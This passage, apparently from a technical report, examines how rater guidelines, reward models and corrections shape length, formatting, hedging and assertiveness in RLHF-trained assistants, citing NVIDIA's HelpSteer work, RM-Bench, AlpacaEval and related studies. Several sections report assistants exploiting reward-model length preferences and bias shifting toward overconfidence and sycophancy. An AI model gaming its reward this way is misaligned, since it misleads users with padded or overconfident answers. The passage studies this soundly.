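AI raters can also influence human raters. When a human rater disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed the rater GPT-4's judgement. Raters found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some of those changes were probably corrections. But if a developer uses AI explanations to check human work, an explanation praising the longer answer as "more detailed" could lead raters to favour length even when their guidelines require them to disregard it.

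## Does the wording change what reward models learn?

A style rule changes an assistant only if raters who read it choose differently, the reward model learns different scores from their choices, and the assistant writes differently after training on those scores. The effect can shrink or grow at each step, so the finished assistant's style is weak evidence about the rule. OpenAI's researchers suspected that an instruction to reward humility had made InstructGPT hedge too much, which was a guess about all three steps.

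The simplest step to test is whether the wording changes raters' labels. Randomly assigned groups of raters can judge the same pairs of answers under instructions that differ only in the style rule. New instructions can reverse an AI rater's verdict, but that doesn't show how much they would change human raters' judgments.

### The same answers with and without criteria

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, ran an experiment with part of this design. They took 900 answers to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were human-written references. Two separate groups of online workers judged the answers. One rated each answer from 1 to 5 by "whatever criteria you think are important". The other marked whether each answer contained any of ten kinds of error and also gave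 it an overall rating.

Three of the ten errors concern style: repetition, irrelevant material, and ignoring a format or length specified in the prompt. None concerns hedging, politeness or unrequested formatting. The table shows the average overall ratings.

| Source of the answers | Rated without criteria | Rated by the group that checked for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | 3.79 | 3.66 |
| MPT 30B | 3.76 | 3.77 |
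| Human-written references | 3.62 | 3.50 |
| Command 52B | 3.59 | 3.51 |
| Command 6B | 3.49 | 3.52 |

Falcon ranked first without the criteria and second with them, as one would expect if the criteria made raters care more about errors. The checking group found irrelevant material in 6.9% of Falcon's answers and formatting failures in 5.0%, compared with 2.2% and 1.1% for MPT. The references fell from third place to last.

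But no average moved by more than 0.13 points, and the published averages have no margins of error. In a second experiment, with Llama 2 13B in place of the references, the checking group rated every model 0.02 to 0.11 points higher, and the order of the models didn't change.

Hosking and colleagues rely on a different result. For almost every kind of error, the overall ratings followed the errors more closely in the group that had checked for them. They call this a priming effect, meaning that looking for certain faults made raters weigh those faults more. But the closer match could also arise because, in the checking group, the same person marked the errors and gave the rating. Someone who wrongly believed that an answer was inaccurate would mark an error and lower the rating, so the two would agree. In the other group, the researchers had to compare one person's rating with other people's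 error marks, which would match less closely even if the criteria had influenced nobody.

The experiment changed the task as well as the wording, because only one group had to look for errors. It therefore comes closer to testing NVIDIA's requirement that raters score several qualities before choosing than to testing a sentence about length in the guidelines.

### Instructions that raters didn't fully follow

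To check that raters were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes replaced an answer with the same model's answer to a different prompt. These answers were off topic, but they should have been no less accurate and no more self-contradictory than the others. Raters correctly marked them as irrelevant, but also reported more factual errors and contradictions in them.

The published instructions state that a correct but irrelevant answer should still pass on factuality and contradiction. The published text lists the seven kinds of error from the second experiment, so raters in the first may have read a slightly different version. If they did read the rule about irrelevant answers, many didn't apply it. The researchers suspect that raters form a quick impression of an answer and let it influence their other ratings.

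A confident tone had a similar effect. In the second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or assertively, then compared the raters' error marks with their own careful check of 300 answers. The table excludes refusals.

| Hidden instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to raters | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
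| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the answers became more assertive, they contained more errors but raters reported fewer, even though the researchers had told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers admit that their own marks aren't strictly unbiased, but the gap between their marks and the raters' is large.

Any guideline that ranks correctness above tone has a problem when an assertive tone misleads raters about accuracy. They sincerely record the assertive answer as the more accurate one, so the guideline favors it. A third group of workers rated how assertive each answer was, and their scores correlated at 0.68 with overall quality. Some of that correlation is probably deserved, because a model may sound surer when it knows the answer.

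Quality ratings rose with answer length until repetition became a problem. Wen and colleagues' raters likewise preferred the longer answer only up to a point.

### Why verbosity mattered less in HelpSteer2

NVIDIA's rating data might suggest that guidelines work. The correlation between raters' verbosity and helpfulness scores fell from 0.2555 in the first HelpSteer collection to 0.0600 in HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues conclude that verbosity had less influence on raters' judgments of helpfulness, and point out that a reward model could learn from this that long answers aren't much more helpful.

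The wording can't explain much of the fall, because it hardly changed while almost everything else did. The researchers derived the HelpSteer2 guidelines mainly from the first set, and the clarifications they describe aren't about length.

| | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of verbosity with helpfulness | 0.2555 | 0.0600 |
| Correlation of answer length with helpfulness | 0.1951 | 0.0845 |
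| Average answer | 497 characters | 1,493 characters |
| Average prompt | 2,492 characters, one turn | 713 characters, 2.8 turns |
| Type of prompt | business tasks with long documents | mostly ChatGPT users' conversations |
| Who wrote the answers | one model | NVIDIA models of several sizes, Mixtral and people |
| Answers to each prompt | 4 | 2, rated one after the other |
| Raters for each answer | 1 | at least 3 |
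| Size of rater pool | about 200 | about 1,000 |

NVIDIA and Scale AI also filtered heavily, discarding about half of all the HelpSteer2 annotations.

The longer answers alone could have weakened the correlation. When answers average 497 characters, many short ones probably leave something out, so more text often means a more complete answer. At three times that length, most answers have already covered the main points. The figures fit this explanation. For each extra 1,000 characters, helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4 rose by about 0.45 points in HelpSteer and about 0.10 in HelpSteer2.

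Using more raters could also have weakened the correlations with helpfulness. If one person gives both scores, a generous rater gives high marks for everything, which makes verbosity and helpfulness seem related. Averaging three people's scores reduces the effect of such habits. This may be why the correlation fell by 77% for verbosity, which raters scored, and by 57% for length, which a computer counted.

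Either explanation could hold even if no rater changed their mind about long answers. The comparison shows that a correlation of this kind can fall by three quarters while the guidelines stay nearly the same. So a developer who rewrote a rule, collected new data and saw a similar fall couldn't conclude that the new rule caused it.

### The reasons raters gave

A second piece of evidence from NVIDIA comes from raters' written explanations. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues had a language model identify the factors discussed in each of 6,618 explanations. Only 5.9% mentioned what the researchers call stylistic factors, and 1.4% mentioned sycophantic ones, such as agreeing with the user's beliefs. The researchers contrast these figures with the stronger effects in earlier research and take them as a sign that their guidance to focus on substance worked.

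The 5.9% for stylistic factors covers only ten qualities of tone, including friendly, funny, persuasive and authoritative. The researchers counted structure (13.5%), concision (19.7%) and verbosity (23.6%) separately. Because one explanation can mention several of these, the share that discussed length or layout is somewhere between 23.6% and 56.8%. Some of those mentions are what the guidelines asked for, since raters had to consider formatting and penalize needless length.

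Raters can also take acceptable reasons from the guidelines, so a rater who likes a confident answer may explain the choice by calling it "more informative". Hosking and colleagues' raters had marked the assertive answers as more accurate, so they would not have written that they trusted those answers because of their tone.

The selection of explanations may also have lowered the figure. For each pair, the researchers picked one explanation at random from the raters whose choice matched the final label. This excluded the explanations of any raters who were swayed by charm but outvoted.

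Most importantly, there was no comparison group. The earlier research used other answers and other raters, so something other than the guidance could explain the difference in results. If a few hundred raters had judged the same pairs without the guidance and mentioned tone in 15% of their explanations, the 5.9% would be good evidence that the guidance changed what raters wrote, though it would not show that tone had stopped affecting their choices.

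### How reward models respond to style

Shen and colleagues' reward model was trained on Anthropic's data, and its scores rose strongly with response length. The raters who produced that data had almost no guidance on style, so reward models trained on ratings from more carefully guided raters might do better.

The wording of rater guidelines doesn't always change what reward models learn. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on four sets of ratings and tested it on RewardBench. It scored 66.1 with HelpSteer, whose raters had a training course and detailed scales, and 88.8 with HelpSteer2, which used nearly the same guidelines. It scored 73.9 with Anthropic's data and 79.1 with OpenAssistant's. RewardBench measures overall accuracy, not length bias, but the order of the scores suggests that guidelines have only a small effect on what a reward model learns.

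RM-Bench isolates style better. It pairs a correct answer with one that contains an error, sometimes a single changed word, so their content differs very little. Each answer has three versions: concise, long, and long with markdown. Matching every version of the correct answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per pair. A comparison is "Normal" if both answers have the same style. It is "Easy" if the correct answer is longer or more formatted, because a preference for elaborate answers would help, and "Hard" if the wrong answer is longer or more formatted. A reward model that ignored style would score the same on all three types.

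In the HelpSteer3 project, Wang and colleagues trained reward models from the same starting model on different sets of preference data. The table's last column, the gap between Easy and Hard, shows how much each reward model relied on style.

| Comparisons used for training | Guidelines | Preferred answers were longer by | Easy | Hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 2024 | – | 91.0% | 64.5% | 26.5 |
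| HelpSteer3, general | 2025 | 8.7% | 90.4% | 67.5% | 22.9 |
| HelpSteer3, science | 2025 | 10.6% | 90.6% | 70.1% | 20.5 |
| HelpSteer3, programming | 2025, plus rules on comments and coding style | 19.4% | 94.0% | 52.2% | 41.8 |
| HelpSteer3, other languages | 2025, plus a rule on answering in the expected language | 3.6% | 86.5% | 80.0% | 6.5 |

The 2025 guidelines stopped ranking formatting as a separate quality and gave length no direct weight in most cases. The gap for general prompts is 3.6 points smaller than under the 2024 guidelines, as NVIDIA would have wanted, but the prompts, the answers and the amount of data also changed. The gaps for the four groups that used the 2025 guidelines range from 6.5 to 41.8, so other differences between the groups affected the gap far more than the change in guidelines did.

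The programming data is the best sign in this table that wording matters. NVIDIA asked those raters to consider whether code had enough comments and followed an established style. The answers they preferred were 19.4% longer, and the reward model trained on their choices scored close to chance when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one. Wang and colleagues attribute the model's high Easy score partly to those instructions. The raters were also professional programmers judging longer answers, so these results can't be attributed to the instructions alone.

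The small gap for other languages is harder to interpret, because those comparisons also had different raters and prompts, shorter answers and weaker preferences. Any of these could have made length matter less.

The data supports the step from labels to reward model. The group whose preferred answers were only slightly longer produced the reward model with the smallest gap, and the group with the largest difference in length produced the one with the largest gap. The other two groups are too close to order. Four groups is a small sample, but the pattern matches the Bradley-Terry formula's prediction.

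### What padding does to a wrong answer

Wang and colleagues also trained an English reward model on the combined general, science and programming comparisons, and compared it with the one trained on other languages. The table shows how often each model preferred the correct answer.

| Correct answer | Wrong answer | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Concise | 84.6% | 84.7% |
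| Concise | Long | 59.8% | 78.3% |
| Concise | Long, with markdown | 54.9% | 76.7% |
| Long | Long | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Long | Long, with markdown | 75.8% | 79.8% |

When both answers had the same style, the two reward models were equally good at spotting the error. When the wrong answer was padded, the English model dropped 24.8 points and the other model dropped 6.4. The English model could still recognize errors, but its preference for longer answers often outweighed them.

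NVIDIA's guidelines placed correctness well above length, and raters probably applied that order in most cases. But a reward model learns a single score for each answer rather than the order itself, so enough extra length can offset a subtle error. This happens more often on RM-Bench than it would with ordinary mistakes because RM-Bench's errors are subtle by design.

### Reward models that now prefer the shorter answer

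Some recent reward models have the opposite fault. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including the leader on RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench. Three were recent models from Skywork, one was a recent model from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth was an older, smaller OpenAssistant model.

They used school math problems, because a solution can be short or long and still be right. For each problem, they generated a correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one of similar length (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). They then compared the incorrect solution with each of the two correct ones. If length didn't matter, a reward model would choose the correct solution equally often in both tests.

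All five showed a significant difference. The older model did no better than chance when the two solutions had similar lengths, but chose the correct one far more often when that one was padded. Several of the newer models chose the correct solution less often when it was long, and sometimes preferred a short wrong solution to a long right one. Fein and colleagues think this is an overcorrection, because the developers of these models had selected their training data to remove the preference for length.

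The test doesn't show that the guidance's wording caused the change. The developers selected their data after people or models had labeled it, and that selection can move a reward model past neutral regardless of the guidance raters read.

RM-Bench would have made the overcorrected models look good, because a reward model that favors short answers does well on Hard comparisons between a concise correct answer and a long wrong one. Fein and colleagues' test is also one-sided, because they padded only the correct solutions. A developer who used either test alone could conclude that a biased model had been fixed, so both kinds of comparison are necessary.

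A preference for short answers is sometimes reasonable. If a padded solution adds nothing, a user may well prefer the short one, and a rule that gives ties to the shorter answer would teach reward models this preference. Fein and colleagues count it as a bias only when it leads the reward model to prefer a wrong answer. Their padding may also have introduced a few mistakes, which would justify some of the penalty.

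They also tested hedging by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some answers. They argue that a reward model should rank a plain correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a plain wrong one. All five models preferred the plain wrong answer to the hedged wrong one. When the correct answer contained the hedge, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. NVIDIA drops pairs in which both answers are invalid, which may contribute to the preference for plain wrong answers because it removes comparisons that could teach a reward model to prefer the hedged wrong answer.

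### From the reward model to the assistant

Wang and colleagues used three of these reward models to train the same assistant, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct: the English model, the model trained on other languages, and an earlier NVIDIA model built on HelpSteer2-Preference. The table gives the results on Arena Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts on which an AI rater judges the answers.

| Reward model | Easy–Hard gap on RM-Bench | Average answer, in characters | Headings per answer | Arena Hard score |
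|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 3,020 | 0.6 | 62.4 |
| English | 21.0 | 10,203 | 9.0 | 87.0 |
| Earlier model, from HelpSteer2-Preference | 44.2 | 3,558 | 2.5 | 80.7 |
| Other languages | 6.5 | 2,946 | 1.3 | 69.8 |

With the English reward model, answers became 238% longer on one benchmark and 279% and 247% longer on two others. The answers that raters preferred were only 9–19% longer than those they rejected. The researchers explain that the assistant exploited this mild preference for longer answers until its own were far longer than typical answers in the labeled data, which averaged about 1,700 characters.

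The RM-Bench gap didn't predict this. The earlier NVIDIA model had twice the English model's gap, yet its assistant's answers grew by only 18%. If the guidelines were the cause, the 2025 rules would have made length bias much worse, but the reward models' own scores suggest the opposite.

The training runs weren't equivalent, though. The run with the English model lasted 430 steps, while the run with the earlier model lasted 100 steps at a learning rate two and a half times as high. Training with the English model at that higher rate collapsed at around step 140. Each run also used the prompts that went with its reward model. RM-Bench tests whether style can outweigh an error when two answers of ordinary length are compared. It doesn't test whether the score keeps rising at 5,000 or 10,000 characters, which determines how long an assistant's answers become.

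The model trained on other languages shows how closely an assistant can follow a pattern in its data. In that data, preferred answers had 263% more headings than rejected ones but 7% more list items. The number of headings in the assistant's answers doubled, while the answers became slightly shorter, with fewer list items and less bold type.

The researchers publish a sample that shows what the extra length contains. A user asks for a folk-style melody in ABC notation, a way of writing music in plain text. The starting model gives a tune and explains the symbols. After training with the English reward model, the assistant introduces the notation and its symbols, gives the tune, explains it again, recommends three pieces of software and ends with five tips for composers. The explanation also wrongly calls the last note a whole note. At the unit length set in the tune, it is a half note.

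Wang and colleagues defend the longer answer, arguing that readers can skip what they don't need more easily than they can ask for what is missing, and that beginners may welcome the background. They suggest that many of the general raters were beginners on such topics, since NVIDIA hadn't required particular expertise from that group. The defense is reasonable for an answer read on a screen, but the user had asked only for a melody, and beginners are the least likely to notice the error.

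Assertiveness may grow in the same way. Hosking and colleagues compared Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, with Command 52B, which Cohere fine-tuned on preference scores without reinforcement learning. Llama's answers sounded more assertive than Command's at the same rated quality. The researchers call this finding preliminary because the models differ in many other ways.

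### An experiment on the wording alone

Neither NVIDIA nor Hosking and colleagues changed only a style rule. An experiment that did could trace the rule's effect through all three steps.

An experiment to test this would randomize raters rather than response pairs, because a rater can't forget a rule after reading it. One group would get guidelines without a rule on length. A second would get the same guidelines plus the rule under test, for instance that ties go to the shorter answer. A third would get the original guidelines plus a rule of similar length unrelated to style, since reading more guidance may itself make raters more careful. All three groups would come from the same company, use the same tool and train for the same time. They would study the same example answers, with verdicts that differ only where the rule requires it.

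The number of pairs depends on how small a change the developer wants to detect:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

n is the number of independent pairs in each group, p₁ is the share of pairs that the longer answer wins without the rule, and p₂ is the share it wins with the rule. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. The last column uses the assumptions of the earlier examples, with β at 0.1.

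| Longer answer wins, without and with the rule | Pairs for each group | Longer answers from the trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 50% | 385 | 98% and 50% |
| 60% and 55% | 1,530 | 98% and 88% |
| 60% and 58% | 9,490 | 98% and 96% |

A rule that reduced how often raters prefer the longer answer from 60% to 55% would halve their excess preference for length. But the assistant would still give the longer answer 88% of the time, unless the developer also optimized it less strongly. An experiment that measured only the raters' labels would therefore overstate how useful the rule is.

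The figures hold only if every judgement is independent, and judgements by the same person are not. If each rater judges 30 pairs and choices by the same rater have a correlation of 0.05, the experiment needs 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45 times as many judgements, or about 3,750 for each group in the middle row. With ten pairs for each rater, the multiplier falls to 1.45, but the developer has to train three times as many people for the same number of judgements. Giving every group the same pairs would offset some of this increase, because some longer answers win under any rule and that variation cancels out when the groups are compared.

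As in a qualifying test, the pairs should include both padded answers and longer answers with a detail the user needs. Each kind needs its own full sample, because the average preference for longer answers could stay the same even if raters made more mistakes on both kinds.

To test whether the wording changes what reward models learn, the developer would train a reward model on each group's unfiltered labels, using the same starting model and settings. This takes more data. NVIDIA used 6,766 pairs for HelpSteer2-Preference, so 7,000 per group would be a reasonable target. Reward models trained on identical labels can still differ by chance, so the developer should train several for each group and check that the groups differ more than repeated runs within a group do. Testing the models on both RM-Bench and Fein and colleagues' math problems would show whether a rule had overcorrected the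 reward model.

The last step is to train an assistant with each reward model, using the same drift penalty, prompts, number of steps and learning rate. The last three differed in NVIDIA's comparison. New human raters who had not seen the rules would then judge the answers for accuracy and usefulness, because an AI rater might share the reward model's bias toward longer answers.

Three groups with 7,000 judgements each would need 21,000 in total. That is about a sixth of the number NVIDIA collected for HelpSteer3-Preference, where at least three raters judged each of the 40,476 pairs. A developer that already collects preferences on that scale could get the labels by giving some of its raters a different page of the guidelines.

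## Correcting the data or the reward model instead

A developer may already have thousands of labels from raters who worked under the old guidelines. Instead of collecting new ones, it can correct the comparisons before training a reward model, change how the reward model learns, or adjust the model's scores afterwards. It can also train the assistant to follow the length a user asks for. Most of these methods were designed for length, which a computer can count.

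### Balancing pairs by length

Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGLM-RLHF*, describe how they trained the assistant ChatGLM on 221,866 comparisons, mostly for use in Chinese. They asked raters to judge helpfulness and safety, and noted that people tend to prefer longer, well-structured answers. They then balanced the data in three steps:

1. For each pair, calculate the difference in length between the two answers, in tokens.
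2. Put pairs with similar differences into the same bucket.
3. Within each bucket, even out the number of pairs that the longer answer won and the number that the shorter one won.

The table applies this to 1,000 invented pairs, dropping pairs at random from the larger group.

| Difference in length | Longer answer won | Shorter answer won | Kept of each | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 tokens | 210 | 190 | 190 | 20 |
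| 50 to 149 tokens | 180 | 120 | 120 | 60 |
| 150 tokens or more | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| All pairs | 590 | 410 | 410 | 180 |

Dropping 180 of the longer answer's 590 wins without using buckets would also make the totals equal. But the longer answer would still win about 58% of the pairs in the bottom bucket and only 43% in the top one, so a reward model could learn that much longer answers are better. Hou and colleagues found that narrower buckets reduce length bias more. But narrower buckets contain fewer pairs, so more of the imbalance that balancing removes is due to chance.

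Balancing assumes that the longer answer should win exactly half the time. In some of the 180 dropped pairs, the longer answer may have contained something the user needed, and the method can't identify those pairs. Hou and colleagues report that their trained assistant won on average 15% more comparisons than its starting model on Chinese tasks, but this measures the effect of their whole training process. They also couldn't remove the reward model's biases entirely.

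A developer can also add pairs instead of dropping them. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee generate pairs of answers designed to separate content quality from verbosity. This keeps every choice the raters made, but it depends on the generated answers differing only in the intended way.

### Removing length by regression

An analyst can use regression to estimate how much length influences a judge, then predict what the judge would have chosen without that influence. As in Arena's style control, the regression includes a style term, here the difference in length between the two answers. After fitting the regression to many comparisons, the analyst sets that term to zero to make the prediction.

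AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 prompts, uses this correction for its length-controlled scores. GPT-4 compares each model's answers with those of a baseline, an earlier version of GPT-4 Turbo. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), by researchers at Meta and New York University, gives scores with and without the correction.

| Model | Average answer, in words | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
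|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 324 | 50% | 50% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 303 | 22.6% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o | 282 | 51.3% | 57.5% |
| Mistral Large | 223 | 21.4% | 32.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 219 | 29.1% | 40.5% |

The correction adds about 11 points for Claude and Mistral, the two models with the shortest answers, and almost nothing for the model whose answers are nearly as long as the baseline's. If the baseline's extra hundred words were useful, the correction scores Claude and Mistral too high.

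The Meta team also showed that the corrected score still depends on length. They gave a Llama 3 model different word limits, and its length-controlled win rate varied from 23% to 29%. They conclude that developers can manipulate the score. But some of the variation may reflect real differences in quality, because a model limited to very few words will leave things out.

AlpacaEval's correction changes only how assistants are ranked. To affect training, a developer can apply regression to the reward model's scores. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) does this with only a batch of scored answers, without changing the preference data or retraining the reward model. For each answer, it fits a line through the scores of answers of similar length and subtracts the part of the score that length predicts.

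Lamparth and colleagues tested this method on five reward models, using each to pick the best of several answers. On AlpacaEval's prompts, the average correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to different prompts were pooled. But among answers to the same prompt, which is the comparison used in training an assistant, the four most recent reward models now favored shorter answers, and for three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one. On school math problems, all five favored longer answers, and the four recent ones did so more strongly than before. With one of them, the accuracy of the chosen answers fell by 3.6 points.

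### A separate score for verbosity

A developer can also have the reward model learn about length separately from quality. Wang and colleagues did this with HelpSteer2 by training a reward model to predict each of the raters' five ratings, including verbosity, instead of a single score. They argue that a reward model trained only on which answer won can confuse length with quality, because longer answers are more often helpful. Predicting verbosity explicitly should help separate the two. The developer can then choose how much weight, if any, to give verbosity.

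This works only if raters keep length out of their helpfulness scores. If they gave padded answers higher helpfulness scores, the reward model would learn to do the same, because the training doesn't require its helpfulness score to be independent of length. The verbosity scores are also noisy, since raters agreed on them less than on helpfulness. A separate verbosity score doesn't guarantee a good reward model, since the same design did much worse on RewardBench with the first HelpSteer data, which also had verbosity ratings.

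ODIN, a 2024 method, trains the reward model to score quality independently of length, which HelpSteer2's design does not do. The model has one output for quality and one for length, and training penalizes any correlation between the quality output and the number of tokens. The developer discards the length output when training the assistant. ODIN needs no verbosity ratings, but it treats any relationship between quality and length as an error.

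### Fitting the shape of the bias

A simple length penalty subtracts the same amount for each token, so it works badly if the bias isn't linear in length. Suppose a reward model gives one extra point for the first 100 tokens and nothing for later ones. A penalty of one point per 100 tokens would cancel the bias for a 100-token answer but subtract two points too many from a 300-token answer.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, measure the shape of the bias before correcting it. They train an ordinary reward model, then train a much smaller model to predict its scores from answer length alone, so the small model can learn only the part of the score that length explains. They then continue training the reward model on the raters' choices, with a penalty for any correlation between its scores and the small model's predictions, rather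 than subtracting the fitted bias directly. They alternate between training the two models every eight steps to keep the estimate of the bias up to date.

In their data, scores rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off much more and sometimes fell slightly. The table shows how often reward models built on two language models agreed with the raters in Anthropic's data.

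| Reward model | All pairs | Pairs the longer answer won | Pairs the shorter answer won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bias fitted | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma2-9B, bias fitted | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

The method nearly closed the gap between the two kinds of pairs for Gemma and cut it by two thirds for Qwen, with little change in overall accuracy. Zhao and colleagues then used the reward models to relabel pairs for training assistants. The Qwen assistant's average answer fell from 254 tokens to 174, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 58.6% to 62.2%. Its ordinary win rate also rose, from 61.7% to 67.3%, so the gain isn't only a result of the length control. The researchers acknowledge that people's preferences may depend partly on length, and that some users ask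 for detailed answers.

### What a correction costs in accuracy

In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) compared several corrections on WebGPT's data, using a 7-billion-parameter model. They balanced pairs in buckets of 10 tokens, trained a version of ODIN, and tested their own method, which adds an output that sets how much length should count for each prompt.

| Reward model | Agrees with raters | Correlation of score with length | Errors when the longer answer won | Errors when the shorter answer won |
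|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced pairs | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Length weighted by prompt | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Balancing and ODIN lowered accuracy by three to four points and more than doubled the errors on what Bu and colleagues call "length-sensitive" data. Bu and colleagues put a pair in this group whenever the chosen answer was at least as long as the rejected one, rather than by reading the prompt. A reward model that always chose the longer answer would be right on nearly all of these pairs and wrong on all the others. Any correction that reduces a preference for length will therefore tend to raise the error rate on the length-sensitive pairs and lower it on the rest, even if it removes only bias.

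The fall in overall accuracy is also ambiguous, because the test labels come from raters who may have favored padding, and a reward model that shares their bias scores higher on those labels.

The starting model's answers averaged 198 tokens. The assistant trained on the ordinary reward model averaged 261, while balancing reduced the average to 125. GPT-4o, acting as an AI rater, compared the other trained assistants' answers with the ordinary assistant's. The balanced assistant won 25% of comparisons and lost 45%. The ODIN assistant, which averaged 206 tokens, won 28% and lost 31%. The assistant trained with prompt-weighted length averaged 228 tokens, winning 37% and losing 28%. GPT-4o may have favored longer answers, which could have exaggerated the balanced assistant's losses.

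Bu and colleagues found that balancing lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 0.1 points on Anthropic's comparisons but by 6.5 points on Stack. Their own method agreed with raters more often than the ordinary reward model did in only two of the five settings they report. In the other three it agreed less often, by one to two points on Stack and on a Llama 3 model, and by less than half a point on a larger version of the original model.

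### When the pressure moves elsewhere

A correction can reduce length and still make the assistant worse in another way, as Lamparth and colleagues found with their length penalty. They call this reward bias substitution. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a recent reward model from Skywork and subtracted a length penalty from each score:

reward = score − λ × tokens / 100

The experiment used three values of λ (0, 4 and 8) with four random seeds each, for 12 runs of 600 steps. The prompts came from UltraFeedback. The table compares the runs without a penalty to those with the largest penalty.

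| Measure | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the assistant expressed, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers to open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Correct answers on a multiple-choice exam | no change | no change |

Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the changes. One likely reason confidence rose is that the penalty discouraged hedges, which take up words and which reward models already tend to score badly. The loss of accuracy is harder to explain, since confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 points. Lamparth and colleagues interpret both changes as pressure shifting from length to other traits, but the experiment doesn't show that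 the extra confidence caused the errors. It also capped answers at 256 tokens during training, so it didn't test the penalty on an assistant that had become extremely wordy.

A penalty on length could also favor sycophancy. The researchers examined 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster anyway were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for differences between models and prompts. In the training experiment, however, sycophancy didn't change significantly.

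Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of test answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the bias elsewhere or gone too far. The reward model would get the same test results in each case, and the difference would appear only in what the assistant writes after training. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train or select answers from at least two different starting models, then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. If quality falls, the developer can try a smaller correction, such as a quarter or half of the original. If a smaller correction improves quality, the original was too strong. If none does, the correction is probably removing useful information along with the bias.

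Raters who are told to prefer brevity may also mark down hedges, but unlike a token penalty, rater guidelines can include credit for necessary hedges.

### Letting the user set the length

The right length for an answer is sometimes unclear because the prompt doesn't specify it. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* gives the example of a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff, which could call for a few sentences or several pages. The researchers used pairs of answers that raters had already judged to train models to obey a length limit in the prompt.

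They began with 3,200 pairs from OpenAssistant and set aside 223 whose answers differed by fewer than 10 words. From each remaining pair they made two new ones, each with a word limit added to the prompt. Suppose raters preferred a 250-word answer to a 120-word one. With a limit of 260 words, both answers comply and the longer one still wins. With a limit between the two lengths, such as 180 words, the longer answer breaks the limit and loses. If raters had preferred the shorter answer, it would win in both new pairs.

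This produced 5,954 new pairs without new judgements, and the developers trained on these together with the originals. On 802 AlpacaEval prompts with added length limits, a Llama 2 model trained on the original pairs alone exceeded the limit 65.8% of the time. Adding the new pairs lowered this to 7.1%. Training with a length penalty instead lowered it only to 45.0%, because a penalty shortens answers in general without teaching the model to stop at a given length. GPT-4 Turbo, which had no such training, exceeded the limits 49.3% of the time.

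The longer answer wins only 1,894 of the new pairs, or 32%, so the models might have learned to be brief even when nobody asked. On prompts without length limits, the average answer fell from 188 words to 158 for one Llama 3 model but rose from 211 to 220 for a Llama 2 model. Win rates on these prompts rose or fell by at most about three points.

The training covered only maximum word counts, always stated in the same sentence, so it didn't include requests such as "write at least 100 words". It also doesn't choose a good length for users who state none, so the developer still has to set a default. The developer can put it in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before a conversation. Anthropic's prompt for Claude 3 told the model to "give concise responses to very simple questions" and thorough ones to complex questions.

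A developer could extend this approach to format and tone, but a computer can't check whether an answer is warm as easily as it can count words. Raters would have to judge whether each answer followed the instruction, which is a narrower question than whether they liked its style.

### Choosing and combining corrections

| Approach | Main cost | What it assumes about raters | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
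| Rewriting the guidelines | New judgements, training and checks | They can recognize padding and will apply the rule | Needed detail, if they call too many pairs ties |
| Balancing pairs | Lost comparisons | Any overall preference for longer answers is a mistake | Credit for useful detail |
| Regression on scores | A batch of scored answers | Whatever length predicts is a mistake | Rankings of answers to the same prompt |
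| Separate verbosity score | A verbosity rating for every answer | They keep length out of their helpfulness scores | Little, but padding may still earn helpfulness |
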